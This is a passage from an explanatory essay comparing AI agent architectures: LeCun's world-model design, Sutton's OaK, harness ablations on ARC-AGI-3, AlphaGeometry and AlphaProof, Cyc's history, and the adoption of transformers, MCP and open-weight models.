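Other researchers have pointed to further omissions. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) credits CoALA with treating factual memory as a separate category, but objects that it lacks separate rules for how facts should persist. A loader's note that "the left door sticks" might be out of date next week, while "glass breaks" will still be true. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) describes CoALA as a blueprint for a single agent. Sumers and colleagues themselves noted that few projects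 had studied how agents should correct or delete memories.

They also asked how much of the framework a stronger model would make unnecessary. A future model might list and evaluate all its options within one long prompt, or even do so inside the network without writing them out. This is the bitter lesson applied to harnesses, which are also designed by hand. Some of this has happened since 2023, as models can now take much longer prompts, so they need to retrieve memories less, and training has taught them to compare alternatives within a single answer. But there is a reason to keep permissions in ordinary code however capable the model becomes, because a limit that the model applies to itself fails whenever the model misapplies it.

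### LeCun's world-model architecture

Yann LeCun and Sutton both reject building the system around a language model. Each has proposed a design with several modules that get nearly all their knowledge from training, though people still choose the modules and how they connect.

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, starts from the observation that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need vast numbers of examples and trials. He thinks the teenager already has a world model, which predicts what will happen if the car takes a bend too fast. His design has six modules:

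- Perception turns camera images into a representation of the van and the parcels.
- The world model predicts how that representation would change after an action.
- The cost module gives each state a number, called its energy, and the agent tries to keep this low. One part, the intrinsic cost, is fixed by the designers. The other, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest total cost.
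- Short-term memory stores states and their costs, which the critic uses for training.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for each parcel left on the dock and 10 for each parcel resting on a fragile one. A loader starting with an empty van finds the plan with the books and tools on the floor, which has a penalty of 0. If somebody has already put the vase on the floor, the loader plans to leave one parcel behind, for a penalty of 1, rather than fill the van by stacking the books on the vase, for a penalty of 10. It then carries out only the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

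LeCun uses the term "guardrails" for costs like the 10 assigned to crushing the vase. The planner takes them into account every time it chooses an action, which is an advantage over a penalty that applied only in training. But the planner can still trade them off against other costs. If the owner raised the cost of leaving a parcel behind to 15, the loader would crush the vase. The guardrail also fails if the world model doesn't predict the damage, which is a real possibility when the vase breaks inside a closed box.

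A critique on the forum LessWrong, also titled *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, argues that much depends on specifying the cost correctly. It argues that even an obvious choice, such as making human pain a cost, could lead a very capable agent to cause a catastrophe. LeCun makes the intrinsic cost untrainable and would let the configurator change it only in simple ways, because more complicated changes could make the agent's basic drives hard to control.

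The training signal for the world model is prediction. Suppose x is a picture of the van, a is the action of putting the books on the floor, and y is the next picture. An encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and training reduces the distance between

Predict(Encode(x), a) and Encode(y).

LeCun calls this a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts the representation of the next picture rather than the picture itself, so it can ignore details such as reflections on the van's wall.

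The encoder can make every prediction perfect by giving every picture the same list of numbers, much as the network in the first section could satisfy the stacking rule by marking every parcel sturdy. The representation is then useless, a failure researchers call collapse. To prevent it, training also has to make the representations informative. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes one method, VICReg, which keeps each number in the list varying by at least a set amount from picture to picture and makes the numbers as independent of each other as possible.

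LeCun also wants world models at several levels. In an example from his lecture *World Models* (2026), an agent in a New York office plans a trip to Paris. At the top level it plans to get to the airport, at the next to take a taxi, and at a lower one to go down to the street. In 2022 LeCun called the configurator the most mysterious part of the design, because he didn't know how it could learn to break a task into such steps.

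He also recognised that some choices, such as a loading order, are all-or-nothing. The planner then can't improve a plan by small adjustments and may need tree search or a logic solver. He hopes learned representations will make such problems smoother, but these older methods remain a fallback in his system, which he proposed partly as an alternative to them.

LeCun's objection to language models concerns the physical world. He argues that predicting the next token, or piece of text, works because there are only so many tokens, and that the method fails for video and other continuous data. In his 2026 lecture he compared a language model's training text, about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, with what a four-year-old has seen. At 2 million bytes a second for 16,000 waking hours, that is

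2 × 10⁶ × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

So the child has received slightly more data, which shows that vision is a rich source. But the child may not have received more information, because what it sees usually changes very little from one moment to the next.

He also says that agents based on language models just map a situation to an action, with no way to imagine the action's effects. That isn't true of the parcel agent above, which tests loading orders in a program before moving anything. His stronger point is that nobody can write such a program for everything that matters in a kitchen or a street, so the agent needs a learned model of those places. But claims about what language models can't do have a poor record. In 2022 LeCun said these models were capable of only very limited reasoning, but in his 2026 slides he grants that AI can write code and win the International Mathematical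 Olympiad.

*From language models to world models*, by the French data protection authority CNIL, reports that LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs in Paris. IBM puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. The research has produced working components. V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of unlabelled video, and one version plans a robot's actions. LeWorldModel, from March 2026, uses a newer way of preventing collapse. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that May 2026 papers from researchers close to LeCun supported the training method but found current models brittle.

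Memory is another weakness. According to *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents*, the 2022 design can keep lasting facts only in the world model's weights, which are hard to update. *LeMémoire* (2026) adds a memory that lasts across tasks. After each action, the agent stores what happened and how it differed from a standard world model's prediction. If parcels slide further than expected in one van, the agent can allow for that on the next load without retraining.

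None of this amounts to the full six-module agent. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AMI's head of world models said the company was in a "research and building phase" and gave no product plans.

### Sutton's OaK

LeCun advises researchers to give up reinforcement learning except for repairing a world model or critic when a plan fails. He argues that a system learns much less per trial from a reward, which is a single number, than from predicting a whole scene. Sutton's design, OaK, puts reinforcement learning at the centre.

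The name stands for "options and knowledge". As the blogger galtay explains, an option is a way of behaving and a condition for stopping, and knowledge is what the agent learns about where its options lead. The agent starts with nothing specific to any world. It learns from its own experience to choose actions, estimate future reward and predict what its actions will do.

MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, lists five steps by which OaK forms new abstractions. For the parcel loader, they might go like this:

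1. The agent creates a new feature, "All the sturdy parcels are on the floor."
2. It sets itself the subproblem of making this true.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem, by loading sturdy parcels and stopping when none are left.
4. It learns a model of the result, for example that the option takes two moves and leaves two free places on top.
5. It uses that model to plan, treating the whole option as one step.

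The agent can then build further features on this one. Choosing among them is hard because almost any combination of measurements could be a feature, but very few are worth creating a subproblem for.

All the parts keep learning while the agent runs, and each learned weight has its own step size, which sets how far one experience can move it. Suppose the agent estimates a 20% chance that a parcel in green wrapping is fragile, and then one breaks. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 60%. With a step size of 0.01, it rises to 20.8%. With the larger step size, the agent adapts quickly to a new supplier but overreacts to a single accident. OaK would also learn the step sizes, by checking how well past learning predicts new experience.

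OaK contains no knowledge of any particular world, so the loader would have to learn the stacking rule by losing reward for broken vases. An owner who wanted a firm rule would therefore still need a separate checker.

Sutton criticizes language models because they stop learning. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports his view that their knowledge comes from the design stage and that further training tends to overwrite it. He therefore doesn't regard them as an example of the bitter lesson, although they owe their success to learning with huge amounts of computation. He also thinks no training phase could cover everything. In a lecture reported by The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, he argued that the world is too big for engineers to prepare all the abstractions in advance, so an agent has to keep forming them while it runs.

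A harness partly addresses this. A language model can save the note "Green parcels from this shop are fragile" and use it the next day without any change to its weights. But some knowledge, such as how a box feels when its contents have shifted, is hard to put into a note. How much this matters depends on how much of a job people can write down and how often developers can retrain the model to learn the rest.

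OaK is further from a working system than LeCun's design. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of Sutton's NeurIPS talk, calls it a vision. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left the company Keen in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time. His new company, Oak Lab, hopes to run such an agent on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

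## Does combining methods by design add ability?

Supporters of unified architectures predict that a network will do better when combined with explicit parts, such as a solver, a rule store or a program that simulates the task. They expect the largest gains on unfamiliar problems with many steps. People who accept Sutton's bitter lesson predict an early gain that shrinks as networks improve, until the money would be better spent on a stronger network or more thinking time.

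Comparing two finished systems rarely tests these predictions, because the systems usually also differ in their language models. For example, *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) compares systems built on a small Llama 2 model with one built on the far more capable GPT-4. A better test is an ablation, in which researchers remove one component, keep everything else the same and repeat the evaluation. Even then, the result holds only for the configuration they tested, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so a memory component that helps one model may not help another.

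### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out what the moves do and what the goal is. The score depends on efficiency as well as progress. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the score for a completed level as (h/a)², capped at 1.15, where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level.

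ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests that the organisation ran in September 2026, using one model with two harnesses on unpublished games. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises older parts of long conversations. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

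Those two figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results, with costs to the nearest thousand dollars, are:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
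| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points, and the adapter is always cheaper. Surprisingly, the adapter helps a lot even when reasoning effort is set to "none". If that setting really turns hidden reasoning off, the adapter has little of it to preserve, so much of the gain must come from keeping the conversation itself.

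OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so they learn to rely on it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. It now publishes scores both with and without those settings.

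So the program around a model can make an enormous difference. But the adapter adds memory, which nearly every design in this debate includes. It has no logic engine, planner or knowledge of the games, so the gap is little evidence about whether engineers should add logic or search. The adapter also changes two things at once, and these scores don't show how much each contributed.

Changing the model can also close part of the gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% on the standard harness.

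Astra's notes are better evidence for the supporters. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" after nearly a decade of arguing for symbolic world models. He has a point, since one of the strongest models available solves these games partly by writing explicit symbols. However, no engineer gave Astra the notation, so its success suggests that symbols are useful, but not that people have to build them in. Marcus adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

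### Adding one requirement at a time

The most direct test of imposed structure comes from Goertzel's own organisation, SingularityNET. Sergey Rodionov had built an ARC-AGI-3 agent that wrote a program simulating each game, kept simplifying it and checked it against past moves. Such checks should expose some cases of a common failure described in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, in which a model noticed the effect of one action but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked.

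But the original agent had all three features at once. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, therefore compared four agents that differ as little as possible:

- The textual agent keeps a written description of the game's rules.
- The executable agent must also maintain a program that simulates the game and another that plans moves.
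- The simplification agent does the same, but regularly receives prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The verification agent also gets a fixed layout for its programs and tools that replay every recorded move. The tools report any cell where the simulation differs from what actually happened.

All four use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and can run Python, so even the textual agent can write throwaway scripts. Rodionov ran each agent once on each of the 25 public games. This table gives the average score, with the cost in brackets as millions of weighted tokens:

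| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 (81) | 33.5 (66) | 30.6 (127) | 39.2 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 (98) | 44.7 (104) | 53.1 (177) | 53.7 (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 (63) | 51.2 (54) | 58.4 (138) | 65.6 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 (68) | 69.7 (74) | 73.1 (163) | 74.8 (222) |

Requiring a simulator on its own lowered the score in three of the four rows. The verification agent scored highest in all four, but it used roughly two to three times as many tokens as the textual agent.

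Its lead looks weaker when token use is taken into account. With GPT-5.5, the textual agent at xhigh effort scored 72.5 using 68 million tokens, while the verification agent at high effort scored 65.6 using 205 million. The same comparison with GPT-5.4 also favours the textual agent, though only by 1.5 points. In both cases, using tokens for more reasoning was more effective than using them for added structure.

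Rodionov then repeated the comparison between the textual and verification agents with GPT-5.6 Sol and a slightly improved harness. At xhigh effort, the textual agent scored 92.3 and the verification agent 99.0. At max effort, the scores were 96.0 and 98.8, and both agents completed all 183 levels. Rodionov had expected the added mechanisms to matter more, but concluded that they were not necessary for this model and these games.

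It is harder to say whether verification helps less as models get stronger. Across the six comparisons, from the weakest model to the strongest, the verification agent led the textual agent by 5.0, 13.1, 6.8, 2.3, 6.6 and 2.8 points, which is not a steady decline. These leads are also hard to compare, because an agent that scores 92 can gain only 8 more points. At xhigh effort, verification removed about 8% of the textual agent's shortfall from 100 with GPT-5.5 and about 87% with GPT-5.6, so by that measure it became more useful.

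Scores from single runs are also noisy. In one game, the verification agent with GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort pursued a wrong idea and scored 4.8, although it had scored 100 on the same game with a weaker model. A score of 100 would have raised its average by 3.8 points, which is more than its lead over the textual agent in that row. The games were also public before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 came out, so the models' training data may have included material about them.

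### Keeping a full record

Fox and colleagues, at Duke University, let the model decide how to play and changed only its memory. Their harness writes every observation, action and outcome to a log, which the model can search with code. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 actions per game, an ordinary coding agent scored 24.0% and the same agent with the log scored 41.2%. The average gain across three leading models was 18 percentage points.

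The agent's score also depended on its tools. With only the ability to read the log, it scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised this to 27.2%, adding Python raised it to 38.3%, and letting the agent write and edit files raised it to 41.2%. So a complete record is of little use to an agent that can't search and analyse it efficiently. Deleting the agent's own files after every call lowered the ordinary agent's score by about four points but made almost no difference to the agent with the log.

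Rodionov's earlier agent, with a prompt of about 600 lines and two helper agents, scored 45.1% under the same limit. That is four points more than the agent with the log, but it took 5.8 times as many tokens. Five runs with the log used fewer tokens in total than one run of Rodionov's agent, and picking the best run of each game gave 60.1%. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers picked the best runs by their scores. Someone using an agent for real work could do the same only with a reliable way to check the results.

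The log agent sometimes built its own structure. In a maze game where the player moves two blocks at once, it wrote a simulator and a search program without being told to, and planned routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without the log averaged 34.2%. When ARC Prize tried Astra in this harness, the model wrote a maze solver, a combat solver and a program that compared predictions with observations.

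The mid-2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition provides some evidence against the idea that smaller models need more help from their designers. ARC Prize reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, found that handmade tools hurt its 27-billion-parameter model, which did better when it improvised. The third-place entry could generate several possible actions and choose among them, but its best run had this feature turned off.

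Later entries did benefit from careful engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard using an open-weight model. Its agents test guesses about a game with short sequences of moves and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices, including compression and further training of the model, rather than to any single component.

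### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

None of these harnesses contains a traditional logic engine. The best-known systems that combine a neural network with one are Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, both from 2024. They are no longer current, but AlphaGeometry's designers measured unusually clearly what each part contributed.

AlphaGeometry proves theorems in plane geometry. Its symbolic engine works out everything that follows from the given facts. If the result isn't among the conclusions, a trained network suggests something to add to the diagram, and the engine runs again. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The network might add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so the engine can conclude that the angles at B and C are equal.

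On 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaGeometry's designers got these results:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Symbolic engine with GPT-4 suggesting additions | 15 |
| Symbolic engine with handwritten rules for additions | 18 |
| Full AlphaGeometry | 25 |

AlphaGeometry clearly beat its individual parts. Later in 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues combined its symbolic engine with Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s, and solved 21 of the problems on a laptop without using a neural network. This reduced AlphaGeometry's lead over the best purely symbolic approach from 11 problems to 4. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry itself raised the total to 27, which supports the idea that different methods fail on different problems.

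AlphaProof covers other kinds of mathematics. Its network proposes steps in Lean, a formal language for proofs, while a search program explores alternatives and Lean's checker rejects invalid steps. Successful proofs then become training data. Switching the checker off after training would not isolate its contribution, because the network has already learned from its results. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and an improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth, together scoring 28 out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

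A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in the 2025 olympiad. Each scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limits and without formal tools. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, also solved five, with proofs checked in Lean. At that level, formal tools were no longer necessary and didn't lead to more solved problems, but they spared people from checking the proofs line by line. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the models and computing budgets differed.

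General models have since gone far beyond olympiad problems. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about graphs, and Faisal mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

Symbolic programs that use no neural network have also improved. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested one called AlexNot on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in which each task gives a few pairs of grids and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. AlexNot searches for short programs that fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks for about $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. ARC Prize lists NVARC's winning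 score as 24.0%, so AlexNot may have added about seven points, if the two test sets are comparable. But the best 2026 entry scored 91.25%, which leaves much less room for a symbolic program to raise the score.

### Three readings of the results

In 2024, AlphaGeometry supported the view that general ability needs explicit structure. Rodionov's textual agent and the 2025 olympiad results count against that view, at least if engineers have to provide the structure. Successful agents still write simulators and search programs, so a purely neural account of their success is incomplete. But the trained network determines what to build, which supports the sceptics' main practical point that engineers don't have to provide the structure.

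Another interpretation is that structure helps until models improve. This fits the history of olympiad mathematics well but the ARC-AGI-3 results less well, because handmade tools hurt some small models and Rodionov's simplification prompts lowered the score only in the weakest setting. A model may need to be fairly capable before it can use the structure it is given.

A third possibility is that structure helps mainly by checking answers. Lean's checker gave AlphaProof a reliable signal to learn from, and Rodionov's verification agent won every comparison. Checking was also behind much of the progress on ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), that year's main theme was the refinement loop, which repeatedly improves a program using feedback. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes one from the company Poetiq. GPT-5.2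 wrote a program for each puzzle, and the system ran it, checked it and fixed the errors. The system reached 75% on the public tasks, about 15 points above the previous best.

Checking seems the most promising of the three explanations, but there is little evidence for it. Rodionov introduced the replay tools together with a fixed program layout, so either could have produced the gain. The verification agent's largest lead over the textual agent was 13.1 points, with GPT-5.4 at xhigh effort. Of those points, 4.1 came with the simulator, 8.4 with simplification and only 0.6 with verification. None of the three explanations accounts for the largest recorded effects, which came from letting a model remember what it had seen and thought.

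A better experiment would give every agent the same full memory, then vary structure and checking separately. One agent would have neither, one would have to maintain a simulator, one would have an external check, and one would have both, as in a small version of Goertzel's factorial tests. The agent with only the check could write down its prediction of the next screen, and the harness could mark the errors. Every agent would have the same total budget, so one without extra parts could use more of it for thinking or further attempts. The test would need models of at least three strengths, several runs per game, and unpublished games hard enough that no agent gets close to 100%.

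If explicit structure is needed, the agents with a simulator should win with every model, and by more on longer games. If structure helps only until models improve, their lead should shrink towards zero with the strongest model. If the benefit comes from checking, the agent with only the check should do about as well as the one with both, and the simulator alone should add little.

Cost is one reason such tests are rare. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) lists several skipped ablations, including one that would have cost about $7,200. But a test of four agents with three models, at five runs per game, would take 60 passes through a set of 25 games. Rodionov completed 21 such passes in under three weeks, using subscriptions that cost $1,800.

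## Which designs researchers have adopted, and why

Controlled tests comparing designs are rare, so most groups choose a design without that evidence. Their choices show which designs they found worth building on, but don't prove which is best.

### Forty years of cognitive architectures

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, found 195 architectures named in 17 surveys, online lists and similar sources, and cited an estimate of about 300 in total. They studied 84 in detail, mostly ones with an implementation, several peer-reviewed papers and at least one practical application. They counted 49 of these as active, which required only a new paper, website update or code change within the previous year.

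The 84 architectures had just over 900 applications, or about 11 each. More than a third were psychology experiments, and nearly a quarter involved robots. These figures measure variety better than use, because a small laboratory demonstration counts as much as TacAir-Soar. Very few architectures had been developed outside universities. Only one, RCS, had industrial uses in robotics, such as automating a stamp distribution centre for the US Postal Service.

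Kotseruba and Tsotsos also found that most architectures couldn't transfer skills between tasks, so researchers built a separate model for each task. Different groups rarely modelled the same experiment. The main exception was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of discs between rods, and even there the groups compared their models with different human data. Someone who adopted an architecture therefore got a theory and some programming tools, but usually little of what earlier users' agents had learned.

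Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning out of their survey because it wasn't yet a unified framework, but they expected it to play some role in future architectures. Deep learning now often supplies the knowledge in these architectures. CogRec and NL2GenSym, both from 2025, use language models to write or extend Soar's rules, and OmegaClaw uses a language model to control Hyperon's logic. These projects show that people still build on Soar and Hyperon, but not how many.

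Neural-symbolic research is also still small. *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, by Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues, describes a week-long seminar of 34 specialists in July 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Attendance at one seminar is weak evidence of a field's size, but the organisers also called their field a "nascent community" and named one conference and one journal as its main outlets. The participants were still discussing whether a language model should count as neural-symbolic.

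### Cyc, a hand-written store of common sense

Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give other programs a written store of common sense, which they all lacked. A group of American technology companies paid for the first decade because they were worried about a Japanese AI programme. *Cyc*, Liu's highly critical history of the project, quotes Lenat's hope that by about 2000 nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc running on it. People would write the basics by hand, and Cyc would then learn the rest by reading and eventually by running its own experiments.

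Lenat and Marcus (2023) explain in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* how Cyc's staff wrote its rules. They looked for places where a writer relied on the reader's common sense. If a text says that someone led a horse into a barn while "its head" was wet, readers know that the head is the horse's, because barns don't have heads. The staff would turn this into a more general statement, such as "animals have heads", check it for exceptions and enter it in a logical language called CycL. Generalising saved a lot of work. For instance, a single rule about the biological classification of species replaced roughly a hundred million separate statements such as "a moose is not a mouse".

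Adding statements to CYC was still very slow. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported about a million statements after 100 person-years of work. By 2023 there were tens of millions, after 2,000 person-years. Liu puts the totals at about 30 million statements and $200 million, or nearly $7 per statement. Lenat and Marcus say that larger teams generally produced less in total than smaller ones.

Cyc's reasoning was also hard to make general. CycL can express almost anything that people say in English, but no known method reasons quickly in such a rich language. Lenat's team switched off Cyc's general theorem prover, which was used as a last resort, after more than a million queries in a row had timed out on it. Cyc relied instead on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one for quadratic equations and one for balancing chemical equations. When a new application ran too slowly, the team asked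 experts what shortcuts they used and often wrote another reasoner. So a customer in a new field might need Cyc's engineers as well as its knowledge.

MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) reports that Lenat's company, Cycorp, was profitable and free of debt, with about half its revenue from US government agencies. Companies mostly paid for help searching several databases with one query. In 2016 Cycorp's commercial partner was working with banks. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing, using an organisational chart which showed that two people had once sat next to each other and a rule that people who sit together know each other. G2's software marketplace listing, *Cyc*, now offers Cyc to hospitals for tasks such as assigning billing codes and contesting refused insurance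 claims.

The best evidence that Cyc worked as a reusable base comes from the Cleveland Clinic, where it helped doctors search patient records. Lenat said the project needed 120,000 new statements, but 95% of the statements used to answer questions were already in Cyc. That is Cycorp's own figure, however, and Liu argues that all of Cyc's known commercial uses resemble ordinary products from companies like IBM and Oracle.

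AI researchers had several reasons not to build on it:

- **Access.** Cycorp offered a small free version, OpenCyc, and a larger one for research. It planned to keep OpenCyc two years or more behind the full system. It withdrew OpenCyc in 2017 and the research version in about 2019.
- **Difficulty.** Every statement belongs to a context, such as "clothing" or "Canadian professional hockey", and by 2010 there were more than 20,000 contexts. Choosing the right one could take a trained specialist several minutes.
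- **Language.** Cyc could turn CycL into stiff but readable English. Turning ordinary English into CycL remained unreliable, so Cyc never learned to read on its own.
- **Evidence.** Cycorp published little and didn't enter Cyc in public benchmarks, so outsiders couldn't tell what it would add to their systems.

Liu had to reconstruct much of this history from old websites and interviews, and the secretive company may have had successes that nobody reported. But secrecy is a serious problem for something that other people are supposed to build on. In his sympathetic obituary, *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus wrote that too few people in AI know what Cyc is, and that many who do consider it a failure.

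### The bases that spread

Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017. It is a shared design, so anyone can write their own version and nobody governs it. Its success is obvious from the models that use it, although nobody can count downloads of a design. GPT models (the T stands for "transformer"), Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's models are all transformers.

PyTorch is a shared library that began at Facebook, now Meta. In 2022 it moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. A programmer describes a network in Python, and PyTorch computes how to adjust the weights and runs the calculations on graphics chips. It doesn't require a transformer or any other design, so people who disagree about how to build general AI can all use it.

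The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard way to connect AI models to tools. Suppose a warehouse wants its parcel loader to use a packing solver. A small program called a server tells the agent harness what the solver can do and what information it needs. The language model writes a request, the harness passes it to the server, and the server returns the loading plan. Connecting 10 harnesses to 50 tools could take 500 separate connectors without a common standard, but takes 60 implementations with one, because each harness and each tool needs to support the standard only once.

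Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported that after a year the protocol had 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits. MCP certainly has far fewer users than downloads, because automated systems often download the same software again each time they rebuild a program. Support from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot is more convincing evidence of adoption, because MCP came from a rival company.

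Anthropic gave up sole control of MCP in December 2025 by donating it to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new body under the Linux Foundation. The foundation started with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block, and another 97 organisations had joined by early 2026. In January OpenAI and Anthropic released a joint extension that lets tools display forms and charts inside a conversation. The Agentic AI Foundation says the neutral arrangement made this possible.

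Open-weight models have no comparable governing body, and each developer decides what to release and under what licence. The spread of these models is hard to measure because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from an investigation by the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published on November 20, 2026. They examined the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairs concluded that companies choose Chinese open-weight models for their price, their performance and the freedom to customise them, and that no American open-weight model offers the same combination.

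IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives figures from the investigation. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so none of this use would appear in sales figures.

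Three companies are too few to show what share of American businesses use these models, and the chairs are making a political case. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and create an American open-weight programme. In Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese industry experts called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies. Both sides treat low cost as a major attraction of the models, though they disagree about the motives and the danger.

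The comparison with Huawei is only partly right, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer stops releasing new ones. But replacing it can be slow. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model in a larger system. The committees also report that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so a company that wants the latest version may not get it on the old terms.

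### Why these and not Cyc?

Performance explains part of the difference. Language models based on the transformer can do a very wide range of tasks, whereas Cyc's users could not check its abilities against a public test. But people do not always choose the most capable option. The House committees describe the Chinese models as close to the frontier but not ahead of it, and MCP makes tools easier for a model to reach without improving its reasoning.

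The transformer also suits modern hardware. During training, it can process all the words of a passage at once, mostly through large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do very quickly. Hitzler and colleagues attribute the growth of deep learning to web-scale data, techniques such as the transformer, and modern hardware. Consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson, faster chips could speed up Cyc's reasoners but wouldn't reduce the work of writing its statements.

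Money has mattered too, though it is partly a result of success. Cyc's $200 million over four decades comes to about $5 million a year, while developing one leading model now costs hundreds of millions. But the transformer's early results didn't require that kind of budget. The largest model in the original 2017 paper trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. The huge investments came after researchers had seen that larger models worked better. They had no similar evidence that spending another $100 million on Cyc would produce a system that could learn by reading.

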